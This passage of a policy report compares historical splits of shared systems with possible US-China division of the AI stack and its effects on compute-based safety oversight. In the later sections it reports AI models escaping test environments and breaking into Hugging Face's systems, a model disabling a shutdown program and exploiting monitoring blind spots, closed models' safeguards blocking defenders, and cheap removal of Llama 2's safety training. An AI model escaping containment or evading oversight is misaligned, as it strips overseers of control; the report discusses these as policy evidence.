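Mueller reserves the word "fragmentation" for a break in the underlying system and treats different platforms on the same architecture as a lesser problem. It may not feel lesser to the people affected, but a break in the underlying system is harder to undo. A government can lift a block in a day, and the site will work as before. If different owners had held the same names under two roots for years, reuniting the roots would mean taking each name away from one of its owners.

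## Which shared systems did split, and which layers of AI resemble them?

The DNS root stayed whole, but governments and companies have duplicated other shared systems. Europe and China built their own satellite navigation. Huawei wrote its own phone software after losing access to Google's. Russia and China set up payment networks alongside SWIFT, and a French company sold satellites advertised as free of American parts subject to export controls. Some of these duplicates work together, as when phones combine signals from several navigation systems, but some apps run only on Huawei's devices.

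### Satellite navigation

Navigation satellites broadcast the exact time and their orbits, and a receiver that picks up signals from at least four of them can calculate its position. The US military built GPS, the first such system, and let civilians use it, but until 2000 it added a random error to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* puts the resulting civilian accuracy at roughly 100 metres and notes that the US government could, in principle, have denied the signal altogether.

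The policy became hard to defend even within the US government. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst, describes how the Department of Transportation ran a programme to cancel out the error that the Department of Defense was adding. In 1996 the Clinton administration promised to end the error within ten years, and the military switched it off in May 2000. The reasoning was partly strategic. If GPS was free and accurate everywhere, other countries might not build rivals and would keep relying on a system the US military controlled.

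Europe and China both built rivals to GPS. According to Millner, Maksim and Huhmann (2022), in *BeiDou*, China decided to do so after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when an unexpected GPS disruption made its military lose track of missiles it had fired. It is unclear whether the United States caused the disruption, but China acted as if it might cause the next one. China's BeiDou system served only China from 2000 and the Asia-Pacific region from 2012. The last satellite of the global version was launched in June 2020, about 24 years after the crisis. China spent billions of yuan over a decade on the second generation alone, according to Chan in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. China also had an agreement to use Russia's system, GLONASS, so a second foreign supplier was not enough for it.

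Europe's Galileo went live in 2016, long after the GPS error had ended. The EU first planned to put Galileo's restricted signal on frequencies that overlapped with the US military's, so the United States could not have jammed that signal in a war without jamming its own. After a dispute with Washington, the EU moved the signal and ended China's part in the project.

Ordinary users have benefited from the duplication. Payload's *GPS Faces Growing Competition from China's BeiDou* explains that modern receivers combine signals from all four global systems, which makes them more accurate. Phones do this even in the United States, which has not licensed GLONASS or BeiDou. Governments still have the separation they wanted, because each owner commands its own satellites and keeps an encrypted signal for its own forces.

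### Phones without Google

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, and the company lost access to Google's version of Android, including the app store. Its replacement, HarmonyOS, was at first closely related to Android and ran Android apps. Sacks (2026), in *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS*, calls 2024 the turning point because a new version that year dropped support for Android apps. Full separation therefore took about five years. Huawei paid for the operating system, but app developers also bear part of the cost because they each have to write and maintain another version of their apps.

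HarmonyOS ran on 24% of smartphones sold in China in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17% a year earlier and ahead of Apple's 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone OS Market Share*. Its worldwide share was 5%, nearly all of it from China, the only country where Huawei sells phones with the system. HarmonyOS had passed 27 million devices by last December, according to Gizmochina's *Huawei's HarmonyOS passes 27 million devices, signaling rapid growth* (2025). By June, Huawei claimed 66 million devices on HarmonyOS 6 alone, according to China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026).

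The system does well at home because China already blocked Google's services, so Chinese buyers gave up little, but a buyer in Madrid or Dubai wants WhatsApp. Sacks counted only about 30,000 apps in March, against Huawei's target of 100,000. Huawei has since claimed to have reached that target and to offer over 400,000 apps in total, according to PhoneArena's *iOS 27 and Android 17 may finally face meaningful competition*. Sacks's count and Huawei's probably don't measure the same thing. But an operating system's usefulness depends on the apps other people write for it, and so far Huawei has assembled enough of them only in China.

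### Payment messages

SWIFT carries instructions between banks but doesn't move the money. If a Russian importer pays a Turkish supplier in euros, the banks involved receive a message listing which accounts to debit and credit, and a bank that holds euro accounts for both sides usually has to take part. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT makes sending these instructions slow and awkward. Other sanctions stop the banks in the middle from handling the money.

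SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU sanctions. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians proposed disconnecting Russian banks too, and Russia's central bank set up its own messaging system, SPFS, the same year. The EU had seven Russian banks removed from SWIFT in March 2022. By then SPFS could carry messages inside Russia, but few foreign banks had joined. Russian banks most lacked foreign banks willing to handle their dollars and euros, and SPFS couldn't supply those. In 2024 the EU barred its companies outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could bring sanctions.

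China opened its own system, CIPS, in 2015, largely to make the renminbi easier to use abroad. SWIFT only carries payment instructions, while CIPS also clears and settles payments in renminbi. Most foreign banks still send their CIPS instructions through SWIFT, so it is misleading to call CIPS a replacement, although China could expand its messaging side if SWIFT cut off Chinese banks.

For both countries, writing the software was easier than getting banks to join, because banks join the payment network that the banks they pay already use.

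### Satellites without American parts

In March 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites and their components from the Commerce Department's export rules to ITAR, the State Department's much stricter rules for arms. A European satellite with a controlled American part now needed the State Department's permission, which ruled out a cheap launch on a Chinese rocket. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and the first one flew in April 2005.

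For years, the controls on satellite exports were Washington's standard example of an export control that backfired. American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reported that Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, and estimated American losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. The industry's trade association later claimed losses of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). An executive at Com Dev, which makes satellite parts, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the company had bought fewer American components because licence delays were "unacceptable".

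Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, rebuts most of this argument. The studies that blamed ITAR usually used data ending before 2009, when the American share was already recovering. It reached 69% in 2013, higher than before the rule, while ITAR still applied. The statistics also record a sale in the year of launch, at least three years after the order, so some of the satellites counted in the years of low share were ordered before the rule. The telecoms crash of 2001 also bankrupted several American customers. At the time, the State Department also blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

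Alcatel's gains have a similar problem. ITAR-free satellites could explain its 2004 share only if that share counts orders rather than launches, because none had flown by then.

Thales Alenia Space, which took over the product line, had dropped it by 2013. State Department investigators found that its best-selling "ITAR-free" model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some US suppliers had never applied for licences.

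In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), a former US export control official called the lost business "permanently lost". The 2013 figure makes that look wrong for finished satellites. It is weaker evidence about component makers, because it counts a satellite assembled by an American company as American regardless of who made the parts. In a US government survey covering 2009 to 2012, 257 respondents said the rules had led foreign organisations to design out American products or avoid buying them. Some of those orders may never have come back.

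### What separates these cases from the root

Four conditions help to explain the different outcomes.

| System | Gain from everyone using the same one | Loss of access | Cost of a substitute | Can users run both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Small | Degraded signal until 2000 | Dozens of satellites, about two decades | Easily | Rivals that work together |
| Phone software | Large, because of apps | Huawei, 2019 | Within reach of one huge company | Not on one phone | Separate system in China |
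| Payment messaging | Very large | Iran 2012, Russia 2022 | Cheap to build, hard to fill with members | Yes | Backups with little reach |
| Satellite parts | Small | Satellites for Chinese launch, 1999 | One redesigned product line | Yes | Abandoned by 2013 |
| DNS root | Very large | None for political reasons | Very cheap | Only while the lists agree | One root |

Cost explains little about which systems split. The DNS root is the cheapest of them to copy and nobody left it, while Europe and China both built navigation satellites, which are among the most expensive. Nearly all the duplicates were built after somebody had lost access or had a serious scare about losing it. The payment system CIPS is a partial exception, since China had its own commercial reasons to build it.

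Losing access to a system leads people to build a duplicate, but how separate the duplicate becomes depends on how users of one system affect users of the other. A driver who uses BeiDou doesn't make GPS less useful to other drivers, and one chip can use both. But HarmonyOS and Android need different apps, so a developer who writes for only one makes the other less useful.

Five cases are too few to prove a rule with four conditions. Four of the five were chosen because somebody built an alternative, so the sample leaves out countries that lost access and went without. The conditions are still more useful than asking whether AI is "like the internet", because AI's layers score very differently on them.

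### A chip is not a name

A domain name works only if other people's computers interpret it the same way. An AI accelerator, by contrast, multiplies large tables of numbers, and the result is just as useful whatever chips other people use. If a laboratory in Shenzhen switches from Nvidia chips to Huawei chips, a laboratory in Texas loses nothing directly. Someone using a chatbot usually can't tell which chip produced the answer.

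Splitting the chip market causes losses by raising costs. In an invented example, designing an accelerator and its software costs $10 billion, and making each chip costs another $5,000. A single supplier selling 5 million chips has to recover $2,000 of the design cost on each, which brings the total cost per chip to $7,000. Now suppose one million of those sales go to a newcomer that spends just as much on design.

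| | Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5 million | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Original supplier after the split | 4 million | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Newcomer | 1 million | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The original supplier's costs rise by 7%, while the newcomer's are twice as high. A split in chips is therefore expensive, mostly for whoever leaves, but both sides still have chips that work. A government that cares more about security of supply than price can pay the difference for as long as it likes. A subsidy can't fix a split in the domain name system, though, because the same name can lead to different places under two conflicting roots.

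Software tools are more like names. When thousands of developers use the same library, a bug that one developer finds gets fixed for everyone, and new employees already know how the library works. If developers split between Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN, each group has to find and fix more bugs itself.

Research benefits from sharing even more, because reusing an idea takes almost no resources. In March 2026, Moonshot published a technique, Attention Residuals, that any American laboratory could try after reading the paper. According to the Rhodium Group, it reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra compute. If laboratories in either country stopped publishing such work, both would use compute to rediscover what the other already knew.

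### The layers compared

| AI layer | Gain from everyone using the same one | Loss of access | Can an outsider afford a substitute? | Can users run both? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Small for users, large for suppliers' scale | Yes, for China | Perhaps China, with lithography in the 2030s | Yes, factories mix tools | Satellite parts |
| Chips | Small, apart from software | Yes, for China | China, at lower quality and volume | Yes, with extra software work | Navigation abroad, HarmonyOS in China |
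| Cloud | Small | Yes, for large Chinese tenants | Yes, if it can get chips | Yes | Payments, for the speed of a cut-off |
| Software tools | Large | Little for open tools; CUDA depends on Nvidia chips | Yes, after years of work | Partly, through compatibility layers | HarmonyOS |
| Open-weight models | Moderate, through shared improvements | Impossible for copies already downloaded | Cheap to adapt, costly to train | Easily | Satellite navigation |
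| Closed models | Small | Yes, including allies in June 2026 | Few can train one | Easily | Payments, for the speed of a cut-off |

The layers of AI resemble these systems only loosely. A cloud company or the developer of a closed model is like SWIFT in that it knows its customers and can drop one in a day. But closed models and cloud services are easier to leave than SWIFT if a good alternative exists, because a company that rents a model doesn't need its own customers to rent the same one, while a bank needs the banks it pays to be on the same network.

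Chips could follow either of two precedents, depending on how well software compatibility layers work. If they work well, buyers outside China could mix Nvidia and Huawei chips much as phones mix navigation signals. If they don't, Huawei's chips could follow HarmonyOS and do well in China but poorly elsewhere. Huawei currently has too few chips for anyone to find out. It tried to export small numbers to the Gulf, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group reports that those efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash.

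Chipmaking equipment resembles satellite parts because buyers can replace one component at a time. YMTC, the Chinese memory maker, reportedly gets over half its tools from Chinese suppliers. Its flash memory depends less on advanced lithography than on etching and deposition, for which Chinese companies make good tools. SMIC can't do the same for advanced processors. The "ITAR-free" satellite contained controlled American parts, and a chip claimed to be all-Chinese may similarly depend on a foreign pump or lens several suppliers down.

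### Will hardware split while models stay porous?

The economist Alicia García-Herrero, writing for Caixin Global in 2026, describes an "asymmetric split" in AI. She argues that hardware can divide into two systems because governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but that no export regime can contain models, which leak through open weights and distillation. She considers this the worst of both worlds, because chips and infrastructure are duplicated while neither side gains real security.

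The evidence on models mostly supports this. Chinese developers' models made up 41% of 2025 downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Many of these models run on American hardware, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Rhodium Group describes an extreme case. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to respond, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

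But downloads overstate how much people rely on Chinese models. Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026) compares the 41% with the models' share of less than 4% of customer spending on Vercel, an American developer platform. Spending understates reliance, because Chinese models are cheap. If they cost a tenth as much per unit of text as other models, 4% of spending would buy about 29% of the text.

The model layer could also become less porous. Washington has threatened to restrict Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has questioned whether their developers are "using stolen materials", according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026). García-Herrero is right that a ban would be hard to enforce against every developer. But banks and hospitals obey the law even when nobody checks, so a ban could still remove much of the paying market. Some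 Chinese developers have already adopted licences that require larger commercial users to negotiate terms, because free downloads earn them almost nothing.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Their weights would still cross borders freely but would be worth less to users. Hardware controls therefore also affect the model layer indirectly, which an account of split hardware beneath easily shared models leaves out.

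On hardware, "can split" needs more care. Rhodium Group scores each layer from 0 to 4, based mainly on market shares.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

In semiconductors, the United States alone barely outscores China. Its power over chips comes from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so an American hardware bloc holds together only as long as they cooperate. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole stack.

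The best argument that hardware will stay interdependent starts from the harm each side could do to the other. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) report that China is probably still 5 to 10 years from making the design software or EUV machines it would need for independence. But China also buys roughly a third of the world's semiconductors, more than any other country. It provided 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy*, and that money helps pay for the next generation of machines.

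China has also shown that it can retaliate. EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025) argues that China's cuts to mineral exports in 2025 forced Washington to start bargaining over controls it had called non-negotiable. In October that year, China announced that it would require licences for magnets made anywhere in the world if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1% of the product's materials. Chipmaking machines use such magnets, nearly all of which contain one of these metals. Full enforcement could have disrupted the supply of the machines that make Nvidia's chips, but China postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

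This is a strong reason to doubt a clean break in the next few years, but a weaker reason to expect the dependence to last, because each threat gives the other side an incentive to escape it. China's share of ASML's sales should fall this year. The truce didn't prevent the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips. Western governments are paying for new mines, though these are slow to open. Meanwhile, the world is becoming more dependent on China for older chips. China made 40% of them in 2025 and should have about half of global capacity by 2030.

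"Hardware" is therefore too broad a category to forecast as a whole. Accelerators are already splitting inside China, and memory will probably follow by the end of the decade. Chinese factories will keep using a mix of Chinese and foreign machines into the 2030s, unless the United States and its partners cut off servicing. Minerals and older chips will remain shared for longer, with China in the stronger position.

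Most other countries won't get their own hardware stack. In the worse of Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2035, middle powers build national data centres and chip factories that are too small to cover their costs. These countries quietly accept Chinese money and components to afford them, and end up more dependent than before.

### Where the comparison with the internet fails

The internet split near the top, where governments block sites and apps, and stayed whole at the base. García-Herrero forecasts the opposite for AI, with a divided base and sharing on top. This is possible because computers have to use the same root list to find each other, while two AI systems built on different chips can exchange text over the ordinary internet without any new shared standard.

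The root also made a poor weapon because it is easy to copy. EUV machines are very hard to copy, so chip controls can hurt their target for a decade or more, which makes the controls more tempting to use and harder to lift. Washington's concessions helped keep the root whole, but it would have to give up far more to make similar concessions on chips.

Russia can keep a backup copy of the DNS root in reserve, and the copy stays nearly as good as the original because the list changes slowly. By contrast, stockpiled chips and downloaded weights lose value every month, and a chip industry kept in reserve would soon be obsolete. A country that wants a spare AI stack for emergencies therefore has to keep improving it, and the cheapest way to fund that is to make its own companies use it all the time.

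A divided chip market would be easier to reunite than a divided DNS root, because nobody would have to give up a domain name. Chip buyers could return to a common supplier one order at a time, as satellite makers returned to American parts. But their governments would have to allow it, and by then each government would have factories and jobs to protect.

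## What would a divided stack do to safety oversight?

Anyone overseeing AI needs to know who is training powerful models and be able to make them change course. Algorithms and finished models are hard to supervise because people can easily copy them. Chips are easier to supervise because officials can count them and their owners can keep others from using them. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can therefore use compute for visibility (seeing who is developing advanced AI), allocation (steering resources towards some projects and away from others) and enforcement (stopping or punishing those who break the rules).

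They also warn that denying a country compute could eventually lead it to build "a wholly separate supply chain", which would weaken all three. How much each would weaken depends on what the overseer still has when a developer moves to other chips.

### What an overseer loses

A divided stack would leave American officials with less information about AI development, though not none. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can rule out a frontier training run by any customer who used too little compute for one. It can often tell training from running a finished model, because serving users takes constant internet traffic. A government can require cloud companies to report this information, or keep a register of who owns each advanced chip, but American officials can do neither for a data centre in China that uses Huawei chips.

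Outside observers can still estimate how much compute a country has. Large data centres need a great deal of power and cooling, and satellites can find most of them, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what runs in it. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies use 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents is good enough for comparing countries, but not for determining whether a particular laboratory has started a particular training run.

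Renting had kept part of this compute within reach of US oversight. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese companies rented 37% of their compute from data centres abroad. Many of the operators of those data centres need American chips, so Washington could have required them to report large training runs. The November rule restricts the rentals instead, though officials could still make reporting a condition of the licences.

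The effect on allocation would be more uneven. A government could still subsidise compute for defensive work at home, such as finding security flaws. Sastry and colleagues also discuss more drastic options, such as an annual limit on AI chip production, or a reserve that buys the newest chips and releases them only as fast as safety work allows. These options work only if nearly everyone depends on the same factories. If TSMC's customers slowed down and SMIC's didn't, developers beyond the policy's reach would gain an advantage. Huawei is producing under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, so the leading laboratories would still lose little of their lead in a short slowdown, but they would lose more as Chinese output grows.

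Threatening to cut off a developer's chips would no longer work once the developer could get comparable chips elsewhere. Governments could still use fines, courts and police to enforce rules on developers in their own countries. China's control over a laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, would probably increase if the laboratory moved its computing to China. A divided stack could therefore have two governments that are each capable of overseeing their own developers but unable to check what the other permits.

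### A reporting rule that misses a quarter of the chips

Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, each equivalent to an H100. Governments with authority over 15 million of them require cloud companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The other 5 million are in countries that don't take part. The chip counts are invented, but the threshold comes from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

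The rule covers three quarters of the chips, but it may cover every large training run or fewer than half of them, depending on whether the remaining chips are spread across small sites or grouped in large clusters. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days. The run would take eight years at a site with 1,000 chips and 29 days on a cluster of 100,000.

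Suppose also that 3 million of the chips under the rule are in clusters of at least 100,000, which counts here as frontier scale.

| Chips outside the rule | Share of all chips | Share of frontier-scale capacity | Time for one site to finish a reportable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million, all in sites of 1,000 | 25% | 0% | 8 years |
| 5 million, of which 1 million in clusters of 100,000 | 25% | 25% | 29 days |
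| 5 million, all in clusters of 100,000 | 25% | 63% | 29 days |
| 200,000, in a single cluster | 1% | 6% | 15 days |

The single cluster in the last row weakens the rule more than the 5 million scattered chips in the first row, even though it has only a twenty-fifth as many chips. An overseer should therefore worry more about one large site it can't inspect than about smuggled chips in small server rooms.

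Oversight also depends on which developers leave. Suppose a reporting rule covers nine of 12 reportable runs a year, and the developers of four of the 12 skip serious safety tests. If careless developers are no more likely to leave than others, the regulator can expect reports on three of those four runs. If developers left to avoid the rule, it may get a report on only one, even though the rule covers 75% of all runs in both cases.

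There are no good public figures for the share of frontier-scale capacity outside American reach. China's share is probably smaller than its share of chips, because many of its chips are weak and are already running models for users. Moonshot's forecast that its releases would take at least twice as long without rented chips also suggests this.

Such a rule would miss some dangerous models even in an undivided world. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the threshold. For this reason, the 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences. Better methods of training across sites could also let a developer split one large run among data centres that each look harmless.

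### How each side tests models now

The US government tests models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both belong to the Commerce Department, which used its export-control powers, not a testing law, to take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

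CAISI also tests Chinese models. It examined Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Exploiting a flaw is usually harder than finding it, so these scores are consistent with Anthropic's finding that an earlier Kimi model could spot the same flaws as Fable 5.

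The two institutes could test K3 without any control over Moonshot's chips because the model was already on the market. But if K3 had scored 90%, the British and American governments would have had only four days to persuade Moonshot, a Chinese company, to hold back the model's weights.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This gives the Chinese government a routine legal way to delay a release, whereas the US government had to improvise one in June. But the rules exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally or sell it only abroad without this review. The technical standard that followed in 2024 lists 31 risks, but most concern content, such as subversion,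 discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could do well on that list and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Independent Chinese testers have examined safety controls as well as content. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions. But AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model could still turn off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and obey deceptive instructions during a long task. Weak containment affects American models as well as Chinese ones. Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, and American companies' models had done the same elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

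Good safeguards also protect less once a developer has published the weights. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an early open-weight model, with one chip and $200. The modified model then answered most requests for harmful information. Testing an open-weight model's safeguards therefore shows how it behaves for users who leave them in place. Because attackers can remove them, the model's underlying ability matters more, and K3's low score on cyberattacks is more reassuring than a high refusal rate would have been.

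### The case that division harms safety

Critics of the controls expect a split to leave each side knowing less about the other. Developers in separate stacks may stop sharing tests and incident reports. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that countries acting alone create national regimes with gaps between them, which people tend to use to get around the rules.

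So far there is little evidence that shared tests have been lost. CAISI tested K3 during a dispute over how Moonshot had built it, and the Chinese group published its criticism of DeepSeek. But both tests depended on Chinese companies releasing their models widely. If Beijing adopts the limits on foreign access that it was considering in July, outsiders will lose their best source of information about Chinese AI, and hardware controls will be at most one of the reasons. No one can show that incident reports between the two countries have declined, because the countries were not exchanging them regularly to begin with.

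The evidence on trust is better. Chinese officials feared that Washington would turn Mythos against them, and the Chinese commerce ministry promised to retaliate in response to the distillation charge. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) still listed mistrust among the obstacles to cooperation. But the two countries also distrust each other over Taiwan and trade, and nobody has separated the effect of the chip controls from the effects of those disputes.

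A lack of information could also make both sides race. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had and came under political pressure to build more of its own. A large Chinese data centre with an unknown purpose might have the same effect on Congress.

Rivalry already gives politicians a reason to reject safety rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is good evidence that rivalry makes politicians less willing to regulate AI, but not that export controls caused the rivalry, since the two countries would be competing in AI even without the controls.

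The last worry is that a laboratory short of compute will cut its safety work first. A hypothetical laboratory with 50,000 chips might need 40,000 of them to train its next model on time, leaving 10,000 for everything else, including safety tests. If it loses 8,000 chips and keeps to its schedule, its total compute falls by 16%, but the compute left for safety tests and other work falls by 80%.

The mechanism is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. No public figures show how much compute Chinese laboratories gave to safety before and after the controls. The available evidence points mildly the other way. DeepSeek's safety controls improved during the shortage, and Moonshot expects to respond to a loss of chips by releasing models later, which it could do without taking chips away from its testers.

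### The case that the controls help

Defenders of the controls argue that each additional developer at the frontier is another organisation that could suffer a theft, make a serious mistake or publish something it can't take back. Tencent's warning and Moonshot's forecast about the loss of rented chips suggest that the controls hold Chinese developers back.

This helps most with open weights. Nobody can recall them after release, so a delay in their capabilities gives everyone else more time. K3's poor result on cyberattacks fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Moonshot may have put less effort into those skills, or its engineers may be behind. No study has measured how much of the gap comes from a shortage of chips.

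Chatham House doubts that the delay will last, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls every year, so controls can't keep a given dangerous ability scarce for long. They add that the compute needed for the best model in the world keeps rising, and the few developers who can afford it will meet new dangers first. Those developers can use the time before cheaper models catch up to build defences.

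A longer lead helps safety only if the leading developers use it to improve safety. Anthropic did so when it gave defenders early access to Mythos. There is no comparable evidence that American developers generally take more care when their Chinese rivals fall further behind. The American companies also compete with each other, and a rule that slows Moonshot does not reduce the pressure OpenAI faces from Google.

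US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who represents Washington in the talks with Beijing, called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A better model can help defenders. But his argument implies that American laboratories should keep moving quickly, whereas the case for a safety lead is that they should use some of that lead to be more cautious.

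Washington could also use the controls to bargain for a safety agreement, for example by offering chips in return for inspections. So far there is no sign that it has offered China such a deal. The conditions on H200 sales cover volumes, customers and military use, but don't require buyers to test their models. Bessent noted "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which suggests that China would concede little to get it. Offering Blackwell chips might get more concessions, but the AI Overwatch Act would rule that out for now.

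### The US-China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI safety throughout these disputes. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials expected Washington to learn from the talks how far China had advanced and what risks and weaknesses it faced. Diplomacy could thus restore a little of the visibility that a hardware split takes away.

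Later in July the White House threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. Analysts thought the dispute endangered the talks, but the talks went ahead. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider economic consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

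Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

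On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide whether an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories is serious enough to report.

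The US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the détente. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

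Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and he insisted that competition would not affect this. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no agreement on military decisions, so the two governments may describe the commitment differently.

By early December, there was no public report that the planned November dialogue had taken place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described it on 24 November as due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

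The year's events count against the claim that chip controls make safety talks impossible, but they don't support the claim that the controls produce safety concessions. The two governments gave up little by agreeing on a warning channel, which doesn't require either to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories. Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreeing on that would be much harder, since a requirement strict enough to matter could delay the models that each government wants to have before the other does.

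## Can oversight be kept without driving others to leave?

When the US government blocks chip sales to a developer, it learns little about what the developer is doing and gives the developer a reason to find another supplier. Governments could instead allow sales with conditions, build those conditions into the hardware, or share control with other countries. They could also oversee AI in ways that don't depend on who supplies the chips.

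Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access can undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and focuses mainly on countries that have few AI chips of their own. Only 30 countries host public cloud sites with such chips. If suppliers shut the others out and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers that Western regulators can't reach. Subsidised access to a monitored cloud would keep more of this activity visible to auditors.

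The evidence that excluded users go underground is uneven. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, so some excluded buyers do. But Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned chatbots, and employees ignoring company policy are weak evidence of how governments behave. The argument is strongest for rented compute, because customers who are excluded no longer use a supplier that could have reported their training runs.

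### Chips sold with checks

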